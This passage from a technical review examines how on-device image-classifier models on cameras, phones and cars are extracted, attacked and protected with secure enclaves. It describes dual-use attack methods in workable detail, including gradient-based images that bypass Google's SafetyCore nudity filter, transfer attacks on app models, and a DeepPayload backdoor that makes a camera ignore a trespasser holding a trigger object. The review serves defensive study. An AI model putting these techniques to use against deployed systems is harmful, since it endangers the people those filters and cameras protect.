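| None | 2,415 | 38.2% |
| Encrypted | 106 | 1.7% |
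| Undetermined | 3,794 | 60.1% |

The search probably overstates the share of unencrypted updates, because a keyword is much easier to find in readable traffic. Wemo plugs and Philips hubs produced 1,714 of the 2,415 readable flows. Only 22 readable flows matched "download", compared with 1,569 for "update", which can also mean a change in a device's status.

The study's other test for encryption has a similar weakness. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly the 256 possible byte values occur in a packet. A score of 0 means that every byte is the same, and a long encrypted file scores close to 1. According to the project page, a device average above 0.85 indicates mostly encrypted traffic. However, a packet of *n* ≤ 256 bytes cannot score more than log<sub>256</sub> *n*. For 100 bytes that is 0.83, so a packet that short stays below the threshold even if it is encrypted. Two cameras and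 a television averaged less than 0.75, because they sent either unencrypted data or many short packets.

Phone apps that control IoT devices often start an update or help carry it out, so *AoT* (Ibrahim, Continella and Bianchi, 2023) examined 23 devices together with their apps. It found dangerous flaws in six software development kits, ready-made components that manufacturers use to build the update function. A search of Google Play showed that 61 popular devices and 1,356 apps relied on these kits. All of those products may have insecure updates, but the search does not show how many download them unencrypted.

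None of these studies reports a model file in the traffic. Paracha and colleagues mention a manufacturer's confidential machine-learning models as an example of content that needs protection, but they could not read the connections they failed to intercept. Through its data repository, NEU-SNS, the group shares the decryption keys for the connections it did intercept under a data-sharing agreement, so other researchers could search that traffic for the TFL3 marker. Finding no models would prove little, because the recordings cover only the minutes after a restart, when a device may have no update to fetch.

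### Models in phone apps

Anyone can download an app from an app store, so researchers can look for models without intercepting traffic or opening a device. In 2019, Xu and colleagues unpacked 16,500 apps from Google Play and extracted 211 models. According to Nayan and colleagues, 19.2 per cent of the models were encrypted and 39.2 per cent were obfuscated, meaning the developer had made them harder to understand.

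*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. The scanner looked for the names of known inference engines and for files with typical model names or locations. After excluding compressed files, which can also have high entropy, it classed a file as encrypted if its entropy was at least 7.99 out of 8. It found models in 1,468 apps, of which 602 (41 per cent) had no encrypted model.

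Many apps contained the same encrypted models. The most common model, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person, was in 81 apps. The sharing may be legitimate, since developers often license models from specialist companies. But a thief who extracts the model from the least protected of the 81 apps can study it to attack all the others.

Most of these models came with the app. Sun and colleagues estimated that another 109 apps download their models when they run, which is closer to how a camera might receive its classifier. Running tens of thousands of apps to watch for downloads was impractical, so they counted apps that contained an inference engine but no model. This method misses apps that come with one model and download others. It also wrongly counts any app whose model the scanner did not recognise. Since the researchers did not record the downloads, the estimate does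 not show how many apps received their models unencrypted.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether encryption kept a model secret once the app was running. They selected 82 apps that appeared to contain encrypted models, ran them on their own phones and used Frida to copy blocks of memory, usually just before the app freed them. They could start the machine-learning feature in only 29 apps, partly because some of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29 (62 per cent, although the paper gives 66 per cent). The same models were in use in 347 apps.

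One developer had encrypted each model separately, then packed the files together and encrypted the package, but the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory. They contacted 12 companies whose apps had exposed models. Five replied, and two said they had no practical way to protect the models.

*A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found 1,883 models in 334 of the 2,907 iPhone apps collected by September 2022. The average model was 0.45 MB, about the size of the camera's classifier. Hu and colleagues describe models in Apple's Core ML format as only partly readable, because the format does not expose the trained weights to outsiders.

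Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, measured how often an attacker could reuse an app's model. Their tool finds the model and the parts of the app needed to run it, then generates a script that uses them for the attacker's own purposes. It worked on 1,250 (83 per cent) of 1,511 popular Google Play apps that used on-device machine learning. An attacker can reuse a model this way without being able to read its weights.

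In the most recent of these scans, *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with TensorFlow Lite models. Of the 1,366 models in those apps, 1,345 were readable and only 21 were encrypted. They extended Sun and colleagues' memory attack and recovered 19 of the 21, compared with seven using the original attack.

### Why the percentages differ

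The scans do not measure the same thing, and their figures do not form a trend.

| Scan | Apps examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2019 | 16,500 | 19% of 211 models encrypted |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 41% of 1,468 apps with models had no encrypted model |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,907 | Models in 11% of the apps |
| Ren and colleagues | 1,511, all using on-device machine learning | Models reusable in 83% of the apps |
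| Huang and colleagues | 63,121 | 98% of 1,366 models readable |

Counting models instead of apps can change the result considerably. Sun and colleagues count an app as protected if it uses encrypted models, even if it also contains readable ones. By that measure 41 per cent of apps were unprotected, but 4,254 of the 6,522 models were readable, which is 65 per cent. (The paper prints 77 per cent beside the same two numbers.)

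The results also depend on which store the apps came from. In the same study, 74 per cent of the Google Play apps with models had no encrypted model, compared with 41 per cent in Tencent's store and 34 per cent in 360 Mobile Assistant. Since 360 Mobile Assistant supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps, the overall figure of 41 per cent mostly reflects one Chinese store. Hu and colleagues deliberately looked for apps likely to contain models. They found models in 27 per cent of the iPhone versions of Android apps already known to have them, but in 8 per cent of the top-rated free apps.

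Huang and colleagues found so few encrypted models partly because they counted only TensorFlow Lite models. In the earlier three-store scan, more than 79 per cent of apps using software from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition models, had encrypted models, compared with around 20 per cent of apps using Google's TensorFlow. Huang and colleagues also relied on typical file names, so they would have missed an encrypted model that the developer had renamed.

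Researchers also disagree about what counts as protection. Sun and colleagues exclude obfuscation because a thief can still run an obfuscated model. They criticise the 2019 scan for treating a model as encrypted whenever the usual software could not read it, since the file might instead be in an unfamiliar format.

### Exposure and actual theft

Researchers have studied phone apps far more than the devices most likely to receive a model over the air. The largest app scans cover tens of thousands of apps, while each traffic study here covers fewer than 100 devices. The traffic studies concentrate on household devices, and none includes a vehicle. Nino, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling IoT Security in Reality*, note that researchers know less about the security of devices built on microcontrollers than about those that run Linux.

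The phone figures are a poor guide to the camera. If the camera's manufacturer doesn't publish the firmware, a researcher has to capture an update or read the flash memory to find the model. That makes casual copying harder, but it also lets the manufacturer leave a model unencrypted for years without an outside scan revealing it.

No one appears to have published a rate of model theft in transit. The traffic studies show where an attacker could intercept a download, and the app scans show which models an attacker could extract. The researchers are the only people known to have intercepted these downloads or extracted these models.

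Theft would also be hard to count. Recording an unencrypted radio transmission changes nothing on the camera or the server, and an owner can read the flash memory without contacting the company. A download from cloud storage may be logged, but it can look like a request from a real camera.

A company is more likely to notice that its model was stolen if the thief uses it in a product. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps shared a licence for machine-learning software, including one licence used by 12 companies. They consider this a sign of probable illegal use. It is evidence that licences were copied, but it does not show that anyone extracted a model.

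A watermark would provide better evidence. It is a hidden change that makes the model give a chosen answer to a special input, so the company can test a suspect product without seeing its weights. Huang and colleagues were able to watermark the models in 327 of the 403 apps they studied. If a competitor's camera gave the chosen answer, the company would have good reason to think it contained a copy of the model. The company still could not tell from that answer whether the thief had taken the model from the network, a gateway or a purchased camera.

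## What attackers can do with a copied model

A thief with a readable copy of the camera's classifier can use it in a competing product, compute images that it misclassifies, search it for traces of its training data or build a tampered version. An unencrypted file recorded from the network works equally well for all of these, because it is the same as the one in the camera's flash. In all the product cases below, however, the attacker worked on a device they held rather than from a recorded download.

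### The SafetyCore case

Google introduced SafetyCore in November 2024 so that other Android apps could check pictures for nudity and similar content without sending them to a server. When Guyomard and colleagues published their study in September 2025, only Google Messages used SafetyCore. Messages blurs flagged pictures and shows a warning.

The three researchers work for Skyld AI, which has a commercial interest in model protection, so they have a reason to present the risk as serious. But they name the phone (a Pixel 6) and the exact software versions, so others can repeat the test.

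The classifier the researchers found among SafetyCore's downloaded files was unencrypted. They could see from the file that the model takes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and returns four numbers. To learn what the numbers meant, they fed it explicit and harmless pictures. Some of the numbers rose above 0.5 for explicit pictures, but none did for harmless ones. They inferred from this and the type of the final layer that the model scores several categories separately. They also inferred which loss function (the measure of error used in training) Google had probably chosen.

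During training, a developer calculates the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker with a copy of the model can keep the weights fixed, calculate how the loss changes with each pixel of an image, and adjust the pixels to increase the loss. Guyomard and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeats this step many times and limits how far each pixel can move from its original value, so the image looks almost unchanged to a person.

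The researchers altered three harmless pictures in this way and sent them to an Android phone. Google Messages blurred all three. The same method should let an explicit picture through, but for ethical reasons the researchers did not demonstrate this.

The researchers conclude that an attacker could bypass the filter completely for any picture, but they show only three pictures, altered in one direction, and report no success rate for a larger set. The attack also depends on the picture arriving intact. The researchers avoided JPEG because its compression removes part of the alteration, so an app that recompressed every picture might weaken the attack.

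### Why 8-bit weights hide little

SafetyCore's model stores its weights as 8-bit integers. An attacker cannot calculate useful gradients through them directly, because rounding turns a smooth function into a series of steps, so the researchers first had to convert the integers back into decimal numbers.

Quantisation converts each weight *w* into an integer *w*<sub>q</sub> by

*w*<sub>q</sub> = clip(round(*w*/*s* + *z*), −128, 127),

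where *s* and *z* are again the scale and zero point, and "clip" replaces any result outside the range with the nearest limit. With the earlier values of 0.02 and 3, a weight of 0.507 gives 0.507/0.02 + 3 = 28.35, which rounds to 28. The reverse formula turns 28 back into 0.5, an error of 0.007.

Rounding moves a number by at most one half, so the rounding error in a recovered weight is at most *s*/2, or 0.01 here. Clipping can cause larger errors, because with these settings any weight above 2.48 or below −2.62 is recovered as that limit. But companies normally choose the scale to cover nearly all the weights, because clipping would harm their own product too.

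An attacker cannot recover the digits lost when the model's weights were rounded, but has little need of them. The device itself uses the rounded weights, so the reconstructed model only has to match those. Guyomard and colleagues converted SafetyCore's model with an existing tool, REOM, and saw no significant difference between the original and their version.

### Gemini Nano and Tesla's Autopilot

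Chrome delivers a much larger model, Google's language model Gemini Nano, to desktop computers and runs it there. The browser checks for new versions whenever it starts, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome*. In *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported copying the model from the browser's folder on disk and explained how to run it outside Chrome's AI features.

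Later reports support this account. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) identifies the file as Gemini Nano, and Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports finding it on a Mac. The user did not have to break any encryption because Chrome had already placed a usable file on the computer.

*From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) describes how app developers can use Apple's tools to encrypt a model with AES-128 and protect it with FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system. An app may download its compiled model from Apple's servers when the user first opens the app. Someone who copied only the encrypted file could not read it.

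Tesla also encrypts the neural network weights that the Autopilot computer in its newer cars downloads, as Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe in *Glitching AP4*. Tesla's server sends the decryption key separately, encrypted with a key held in the car's hardware, much like the key-pair method in SUIT. The decrypted weights stay in protected memory inside the neural processor.

The researchers attacked this computer by briefly lowering the supply voltage of its security processor during startup, which made the processor accept a false root certificate. They succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about once every six seconds at 33 attempts a second, though they measured this rate on only one chip. They list the weight key among the secrets an attacker can extract and consider the weights under threat, but they do not report decrypting any weights.

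Other attacks on Autopilot computers also start from the device. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023) describes voltage glitching that gave researchers code, user data and several keys, including the one that identifies the computer to Tesla. Katze (2025), in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, reports a flaw in an Nvidia chip's start-up code that also affects Autopilot 2 and 2.5. Nvidia cannot patch it in chips already sold. These accounts are evidence that attackers can reach the keys and software around Tesla's models, but none reports that anyone has copied a driving network.

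### Direct reuse

The simplest use of a stolen model is to run it, for example in a competing camera. The DeMistify experiment described earlier showed that models from most of the tested apps could be reused.

It is hard to tell whether anyone uses stolen models in their own apps. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) compared 267 TensorFlow Lite models from 101 Android apps. Of these, 182 were identical models from a Google vision framework that developers can use openly. The rest included seven pairs of identical models in different apps. The researchers could not tell whether one developer had stolen from another or both had used the same public model.

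Partial copies are even more ambiguous. One app's model matched another app's exactly except for an extra layer. A thief could make such a model by adapting a stolen one, but developers also make them by fine-tuning a public pre-trained network, which means training some of its layers, usually the last few, on their own data.

### Adversarial examples in Android apps

Attackers can develop attacks on a fine-tuned model by using the public model it was built from, an approach that two studies of Android apps tested. At the time, Google no longer offered a tool for converting a TensorFlow Lite model back into a form that allowed gradient calculations. The researchers therefore used the extracted model to identify the public model, computed adversarial examples on the public model and tried them on the app's model.

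In the 2021 study, Huang and colleagues tested ten apps whose models came from MobileNet, a family of small image classifiers. They collected ten pictures for each app and altered them with 11 algorithms. On average, 23 per cent of the altered pictures fooled the app's model, compared with 7 per cent when the researchers used a randomly chosen public model instead of the matching one. Averages for individual apps ranged from 4 per cent for one that detects spoiled fruit to 57 per cent for one that identifies skin cancers. The researchers describe all ten apps as successfully attacked, but most of the altered pictures failed against some of them.

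Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, improved the method by retraining the public model that the app's model was derived from. They trained it to distinguish one class, such as stop signs, from everything else, so that it resembled the app's model more closely for that class. In a stronger version, they first ran the app's model to find which other class it most often confused with the target, then trained the public model to tell the two apart.

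They measured the improvement on models they had fine-tuned themselves from MobileNetV2, using 50 pictures of one class for each task. The table gives the share of altered pictures that the model misclassified.

| Pictures | Public ancestor only | Retrained ancestor | Retrained against the most confused class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 34% | 72% | 78% |
| Bougainvillea flowers | 14% | 38% | 48% |
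| Aeroplanes | 6% | 14% | 24% |

The attack's success also depended on which base model the target was built from. For the flowers, the strongest version of the attack fooled the target 44 per cent of the time with MobileNetV2 in one set of trials, but only 22 per cent with InceptionV3 and 20 per cent with ResNet50V2.

Huang and Chen then tried attacks on 53 real apps with fine-tuned models and succeeded with 38 of them, or 71.7 per cent. This is the share of apps in which altered pictures could deceive the model, so it is not directly comparable with the 23 per cent from 2021, which is a share of pictures. An app can count as a success even if many altered pictures fail to deceive its model.

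With today's conversion tools, an attacker can often compute gradients on the stolen model itself instead of its ancestor, as the SafetyCore researchers did. The percentages therefore probably underestimate what a thief with a readable file could do. They may be too high for the security camera, though, because both studies altered image files, while an intruder in front of a camera has to change something in the scene.

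### Traces of the training data

A model's weights depend on the pictures it learned from, so a thief may try to use the weights to learn about those pictures. In model inversion, the attacker starts with an arbitrary picture and adjusts it until the model gives a high score for a chosen class, hoping that the result will resemble the training pictures. In membership inference, the attacker already has a picture and tries to determine whether it was in the training set, for example by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it.

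Guyomard and colleagues tried model inversion on SafetyCore, but the calculation quickly broke down. They say this was probably because the training pictures within each category varied too much for the method to settle on a common image, and possibly because the categories share features.

One failed attempt is weak evidence that copied models are safe in this respect. If the company had trained the camera to recognise particular residents, each class would contain pictures of one person's face. These would be much more alike, so the first reason for the failure would not apply. Nayan and colleagues warn that an extracted model makes membership inference easier, but their experiments cover extraction, not what an attacker learns about the training data afterwards.

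### Tampered models

An attacker can also modify the copied model and try to put it back on a device. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smart camera that watches for trespassers. The attacker adds a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. The camera works normally until someone walks into view holding the trigger object, then fails to report them.

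Earlier backdoors required the attacker to train or retrain the model. Li and colleagues instead add a small second network beside the original, which looks only for the trigger. Its answer becomes a switch *m*, equal to 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. If the original model would answer *a* and the attacker wants *b*, the combined model returns

*y* = *m* · *b* + (1 − *m*) · *a*.

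The original weights do not change, and the attacker needs none of the company's training data.

The researchers tested the trigger network on photographs from 30 people. It recognised 89.3 per cent of the pictures that contained the trigger, a warning icon on a phone screen. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5 per cent also includes correct answers on pictures without the icon. A hand-written sign worked as the trigger in only 58.1 per cent of cases. Adding the network slowed five standard image classifiers by less than 2 milliseconds and reduced their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, so an owner would be unlikely to notice it.

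They then inserted the backdoor into models from 116 Android apps, and 54 of the apps still ran normally. They counted an app as a success if it did not crash, and they showed the backdoor at work in three examples. In one, an app that reads out banknotes for blind users took a marked 20-euro note for 500 Hungarian forints. The other 62 apps failed for these reasons:

| Reason for failure | Apps |
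|---|---|
| The app had protection against modified copies | 34 |
| The tool could not decode the model | 18 |
| The model did not take colour pictures as input | 8 |
| The model used an incompatible number format | 2 |

The attack failed on some apps, including smart-home camera apps. Only the protection against modified copies was a deliberate defence, and Li and colleagues expect a more complete tool to overcome the other problems.

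The experiment shows that apps will run a tampered model, but provides less evidence of how an attacker would deliver one. The researchers changed the model inside the app package, so a real attacker would have to persuade people to install the altered app. They mention intercepting a model download and replacing the file, but did not test this attack.

A working signature check on the security camera would stop that replacement. The stolen model helps an attacker prepare a convincing substitute, but it does not contain the company's signing key. An attacker who owns a camera may be able to disable its check and install the substitute, but this affects only that camera. To install it on other cameras, the attacker needs the signing key, a flaw in the check or access to each device.

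### One copy and a whole fleet

A picture that fools the thief's copy (an adversarial example) will also fool every other device with the same weights and software, because they all give the same answer to the same input. Guyomard and colleagues emphasise this point for SafetyCore, because Android devices share one model.

An attacker who has copied a camera's model can use it to develop an adversarial example, which is an input designed to fool the model. Experimenting on a customer's camera would risk setting off an alarm with each failed attempt. With a copy, the attacker can do all the testing on their own computer and show a customer's camera only the finished example.

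Shared weights are most dangerous when the input also reaches each device unchanged. SafetyCore receives a picture as a file, so the pixels can be identical on every phone. But two cameras capture the same printed pattern from different distances and in different light, so one that works in one driveway may fail in the next. The attacker can test many variations on the copied model to account for these differences, but this makes the search harder.

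The company cannot stop the attacks by blocking each misleading picture it discovers, because an attacker can keep generating variants. It can train the model on many adversarial examples, but Guyomard and colleagues note that this often reduces the model's normal performance. Replacing the model may make old adversarial examples useless, but the company then has to deliver the new model to every camera. This gives thieves another file to copy, and any camera that misses the update remains vulnerable to the old examples.

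The damage can also extend beyond one company's products. In the 2021 study, Huang and colleagues found that attacks worked better on models that more closely resembled their public ancestor, with a correlation of 0.93. That result came from ten models, too few to establish the exact relationship, but it suggests that fleets from different manufacturers can share weaknesses if their models have a common ancestor. A company can reduce the risk by giving each device a different variant of its model, as the research scheme VeilNN does.

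### What a file adds to query access

Anyone who buys a camera can show it pictures and observe the results. A stolen model file is therefore harmful only to the extent that it lets a thief do more than an owner can already do by querying the device.

Nayan and colleagues argue that an extracted model may be of little immediate use. The thief may not know what input the model takes or what its outputs mean, because that information is often in the app's code. The model's purpose may also be unclear, or the developer may have obfuscated or encrypted the model. They think a thief is most likely to succeed with a model that uses a popular format and performs a common task.

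The experiments support part of this argument. Some of the 15 apps that Huang and Chen failed to attack lacked a label file, so the researchers could not choose a target class. Others performed rare tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer, for which the researchers could not collect enough pictures. But the SafetyCore researchers worked out the inputs and outputs from the model file and a few test pictures, and DeMistify recovered much of the surrounding code automatically. For a camera that distinguishes people, animals and cars, a thief could probably identify the three outputs in minutes.

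*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (Tencent Keen Security Lab, 2019) describes the best example of attackers who had the software but could not read the model. The researchers had full control of the Autopilot computer in a Model S, and its firmware was unencrypted. But they treated the network that detected rain on the windscreen as a black box, because it used 8-bit calculations and some private layers that Tesla had compiled into machine code. Other code cropped the camera's pictures and adjusted their brightness range before the networks received them.

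They attacked the network with queries instead. Each one took at least a second, because they had to upload a picture to the car and wait for the answer. This made many standard methods impractical. For a model with SafetyCore's input size, estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time would take more than

224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 queries,

or almost 42 hours for a single step. Better methods need far fewer queries, but someone with readable weights can calculate the complete gradient in one pass through the network.

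The Tencent team chose a method that starts with 50 random noise patterns, tests each one on the car and moves them all towards the best results so far, without using gradients. The altered picture looked almost the same as the original, but the network's rain score for a dry windscreen rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204 and the wipers started.

The team could not reproduce such fine noise outside the computer, so they displayed larger patterns on a television and used the car's own camera to find one that worked. Tesla dismissed the demonstration as "not a real-world situation that drivers would face", according to Electrek. In another test, the car mistook a few small stickers on the road for a lane marking that led into the oncoming lane. Neither attack requires breaking into the target car.

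These results show that an attacker can find dangerous inputs without readable weights. But the researchers had better access than an ordinary owner, who would see only whether the wipers moved. They controlled the computer, so they could insert pictures directly and use the exact rain score to check whether each change had helped.

None of these studies measures how much more harm an attacker can do with a stolen file than with query access to the same model. Huang and colleagues obtained the 7 per cent success rate in the 2021 study with a randomly chosen public model and did not use queries to improve the pictures, so it doesn't measure what query access allows. The difference between 7 and 23 per cent shows how much it helps to know the model's ancestor.

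A thief who has the model file can avoid defences that depend on controlling queries, provided the model can run without them. Nayan and colleagues describe PRADA, which looks for suspicious patterns in the inputs, and Prediction Poison, which slightly alters the outputs. Prediction Poison reduced the accuracy of imitation models by up to 65 per cent while lowering the original's by 1 to 2 per cent.

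A model file that a thief cannot read may still be worth copying if it runs on other hardware. A desktop computer could probably run the 500 KB classifier on hundreds of pictures a second, compared with at most one a second in the Tesla experiment, and the thief would see its exact scores instead of only an alarm.

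## Prototypes that run models in a secure enclave

Researchers have built several prototypes that decrypt and run a model only inside a secure enclave, on hardware ranging from a microcontroller with 256 KB of memory to a phone-class processor with an AI accelerator. Most use TrustZone, the enclave technology in Arm processors. The prototypes show that a device can run a protected model with little extra delay, but few of the experiments included delivering the model to the device.

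### How TrustZone divides a processor

TrustZone has one version for application processors, the kind in phones and Linux-based cameras, and another for microcontrollers. On an application processor, Linux and its apps run in the Normal World, and a small separate operating system runs in the Secure World. The processor switches between them through a program called the secure monitor. A hardware controller marks each range of memory as secure or non-secure and blocks Normal World software from reading the secure ranges. Secure World software can read all of the memory.

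Many prototypes use OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the Secure World. It runs small programs, known as trusted applications, that Linux software calls through shared memory. *WaTZ* (Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues, 2022) measured these calls on a development board that costs about $100. Entering the Secure World took 86 microseconds and returning took 20, a delay that hardly matters if the whole model runs in a single call.

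Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the device sets aside a fixed amount for the Secure World when it starts. *GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual amount under OP-TEE as 16 to 64 MB. In *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a MobileNet classifier required 133 MB for its weights, its intermediate results and OP-TEE itself. They changed only 32 lines of OP-TEE to enlarge the secure region on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ and fit the whole model, but Linux can't use the reassigned memory. The camera's 500 KB classifier should fit without this change.

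On a microcontroller, TrustZone has no secure monitor and the chip has no virtual memory. Secure World code assigns each region of memory to one world or the other at start-up, and can reassign some regions while the device is running. Normal World code can enter the Secure World only at specially marked entry points. The Secure World usually has tens of kilobytes of its own memory. Many microcontrollers lack TrustZone, including the Cortex-M4 chip on the NUCLEO-L4R5ZI board in the earlier example.

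Both versions depend on secure boot, which stops an attacker from replacing the Secure World's software with a version that leaks models. The device starts from a program in read-only memory, which checks the signature on the next program before running it. Each program then checks the next in the same way until the Secure World is running. The manufacturer stores the public key for the first check in fuses, tiny components in the chip that nobody can rewrite.

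### Decrypting a model with a key in the fuses

Fuses can also hold a secret key. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, from Ghent University and Aalto University, describes a design in which the company prepares each device by generating a random key and burning it into fuses that only the Secure World can read. It also installs OP-TEE and a trusted application for running models. To deliver a model, the company encrypts and signs it, and the device then handles it as follows:

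1. A Normal World program receives the encrypted file and places it in shared memory.
2. The trusted application verifies the company's signature.
3. It derives the decryption key from the key in the fuses.
4. It decrypts the file with AES-GCM, which also detects any alteration.
5. It runs the model and returns the answer to the Normal World.

The third step uses a standard method from NIST, the US standards institute. In the prototype, the trusted application computes

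*K* = CMAC(*K*<sub>fuse</sub>, 1 ‖ "ekb" ‖ 0 ‖ "encryption" ‖ 128),

where *K*<sub>fuse</sub> is the key in the fuses and ‖ joins the pieces together. The 1 is a counter, the 0 is a separator and 128 is the length of the result in bits. CMAC is a function built from AES, and its output looks random to anyone who doesn't know *K*<sub>fuse</sub>. The company kept a copy of the key, so it can compute the same *K* and encrypt the model with it. Deriving the key this way lets the company switch to a different encryption method later, even though it can never change the fuses.

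The two text labels are fixed in the prototype, so every model sent to a device uses the same *K*. The company must therefore never repeat a nonce, and a thief who obtained *K* could decrypt every version they had recorded. SUIT, by contrast, requires a new content key for each file.

The design also encrypts the model directly under *K*, without a separate content key, so a company with 100,000 cameras would have to encrypt the model 100,000 times or burn the same key into every camera. A shared fuse key would be even riskier than the shared wrapping key that Tschofenig and colleagues discourage, because the company could not replace it after a leak. The researchers tested a single device, where this problem does not arise. A company could solve it by using *K* only to unwrap a content key.

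The main advantage of a fuse key is that it works offline. A camera that restarts during an internet outage can still decrypt the model in its flash memory.

### Releasing the key after attestation

A company can instead release the model or its key only after the device passes attestation. Oesch and colleagues note that the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, RFC 9334, describes this arrangement. WaTZ implements it on TrustZone, which has no built-in attestation.

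The WaTZ board has a 256-bit secret key in its fuses. At each start, the Secure World uses it to generate the same pair of signing keys, and the company keeps a list of the public keys of its genuine devices. The exchange then has four steps:

1. The enclave generates a temporary key pair and sends the public half to the server.
2. The server returns a temporary public key of its own and signs both. The two sides can now compute a shared secret, as in TLS.
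3. The enclave checks that the signature comes from the server whose public key is built into its application. It then sends an attestation containing the application's hash, the WaTZ version, the device's public key and a hash of both temporary keys, all signed by the device.
4. The server checks the signature, looks up the device on its list and compares the application's hash with the approved ones. If everything matches, it sends the secret data, encrypted with AES-GCM.

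Including the temporary keys in the attestation prevents an attacker from recording one and presenting it again in another session.

Ménétrey and colleagues measured the complete exchange at 1.75 seconds for 100 KB of data and 1.79 seconds for 1 MB. Public-key operations took most of that time, so a 500 KB model would take about as long. Encrypting or decrypting half a megabyte took about 3 milliseconds. A delay of under two seconds is acceptable for an update that arrives every few months.

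However, the server and the enclave were two programs on the same board, so the test involved no real network. The data consisted of iris flower measurements, not a model. The researchers copied the measurements repeatedly to reach the required size, and a tiny neural network inside the enclave trained on them. They also ran an automated checker called Scyther, which assumes that an attacker controls the whole connection but cannot break the cryptography. It found no flaw, which is good evidence for the protocol's design but does not rule out mistakes in the code.

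Attestation lets the company refuse a device that it no longer trusts or that runs outdated software. With a fuse key, the company gets no attestation report, and any device with the right key can decrypt the file. The Ghent and Aalto researchers nevertheless rejected WaTZ's approach because some devices have to start without an internet connection.

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that receives the model from the company's server after attestation, encrypts it under a key that only the same enclave can obtain, and saves it in ordinary storage. At later starts, the enclave decrypts the saved copy. The company can still check the device before sending each new model, but it cannot stop the device from using one it has already saved.

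### The Ghent and Aalto test

Most AI software can't run in OP-TEE, which lacks a full C library and doesn't allow a trusted application to use several threads. The Ghent and Aalto researchers avoided rewriting it by converting the model into WebAssembly, a program format that many kinds of processor can run. Their tool turns the model, including its weights, into C code, which a compiler then turns into a WebAssembly program. The trusted application, which they adapted from WaTZ, contains the software to run this program. The tool supports only about half the operations in the ONNX model format, so it can't convert some models.

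One test ran MobileNetV2, a 14 MB image classifier, 500 times in each of three settings. It used an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful board for robots and cameras.

| Program and location | Average time relative to native code on Linux |
|---|---|
| Native code on Linux | 1.00 |
| WebAssembly on Linux | 1.92 |
| WebAssembly in the enclave | 2.03 |

Moving the WebAssembly program into the enclave added 5.6 per cent to the running time. Converting the model to WebAssembly slowed it much more, nearly doubling the running time even outside the enclave. These ratios are more useful than the times in the paper, which are all under half a millisecond. That is implausibly fast for the processor alone, because MobileNetV2 performs about 300 million multiplications per picture. The times would make more sense in milliseconds than in the microseconds printed.

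The researchers could not measure native code in the enclave because the trusted application was too large for OP-TEE to load. They were able to compare WebAssembly with native code there using PolyBench, a collection of small numerical programs. Inside the enclave, WebAssembly was 22 per cent slower than native code, but only 1.4 per cent slower than it was on Linux. Both tests suggest that TrustZone itself slows calculations very little.

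For these run-time tests, the researchers used a program they had already decrypted and skipped the signature check. In separate start-up tests with encrypted files of 1 to 10 MB, decryption time increased in proportion to file size. A camera would have that delay each time it loaded the model, not for every picture.

The comparison also leaves out the Jetson's graphics processor, which the prototype cannot use. A product that already runs its model on that processor would probably slow down by much more than a factor of two if it moved the model into this enclave.

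### A model larger than the secure memory

Even a small model may not fit in a microcontroller's Secure World. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a board with a 110 MHz Cortex-M33 processor, 512 KB of flash and 256 KB of working memory. Only 64 KB of that memory belongs to the Secure World, and the image classifier takes up 76 KB.

The usual solution is split protection, which keeps only part of the model in the enclave. SecureQNN (2025), an earlier design for microcontrollers with TrustZone, works this way, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part from the rest. It also needs inference code in the Secure World, next to the device's keys, so an attacker might use a bug in that code to reach the keys.

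VECODI keeps the inference code out of the Secure World by creating a third environment, which the researchers call Shangri-La. This environment uses the larger Normal World memory, but the Secure World controls who can read it:

1. The Secure World checks the inference code and the unencrypted part of the model against a stored hash.
2. It marks the memory they occupy as secure, along with a region of working memory, and decrypts the private layers into that region.
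3. When a request arrives, it checks the requester's signature, turns off interrupts and marks the memory as non-secure.
4. The inference code reads the camera and runs the model.
5. The Secure World erases the intermediate results, marks the memory as secure again and turns interrupts back on.

The weights are in non-secure memory while the model runs, but the chip has only one processor core, so with interrupts off, no other program can run until the Secure World has locked the memory again. The design also needs a controller that prevents other hardware on the chip from copying the memory directly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an earlier system, Offline Model Guard, that also protects a model in Normal World memory. It builds on a technique that needs several processor cores, so it would not work on this board.

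An unexpected reset could leave decrypted weights in ordinary memory. Kiri and colleagues propose that the Secure World erase this memory at the next start, before any other software can read it.

The researchers averaged their measurements over 100 runs.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| One inference in the comparison program | 1,160.93 ms |
| One inference with VECODI | 1,161.76 ms |
| Setting up the environment and decrypting the private layers | 76.57 ms |
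| Changing who may use the model, or how often | 457.03 ms |
| Signing a proof of the result | 230.38 ms |
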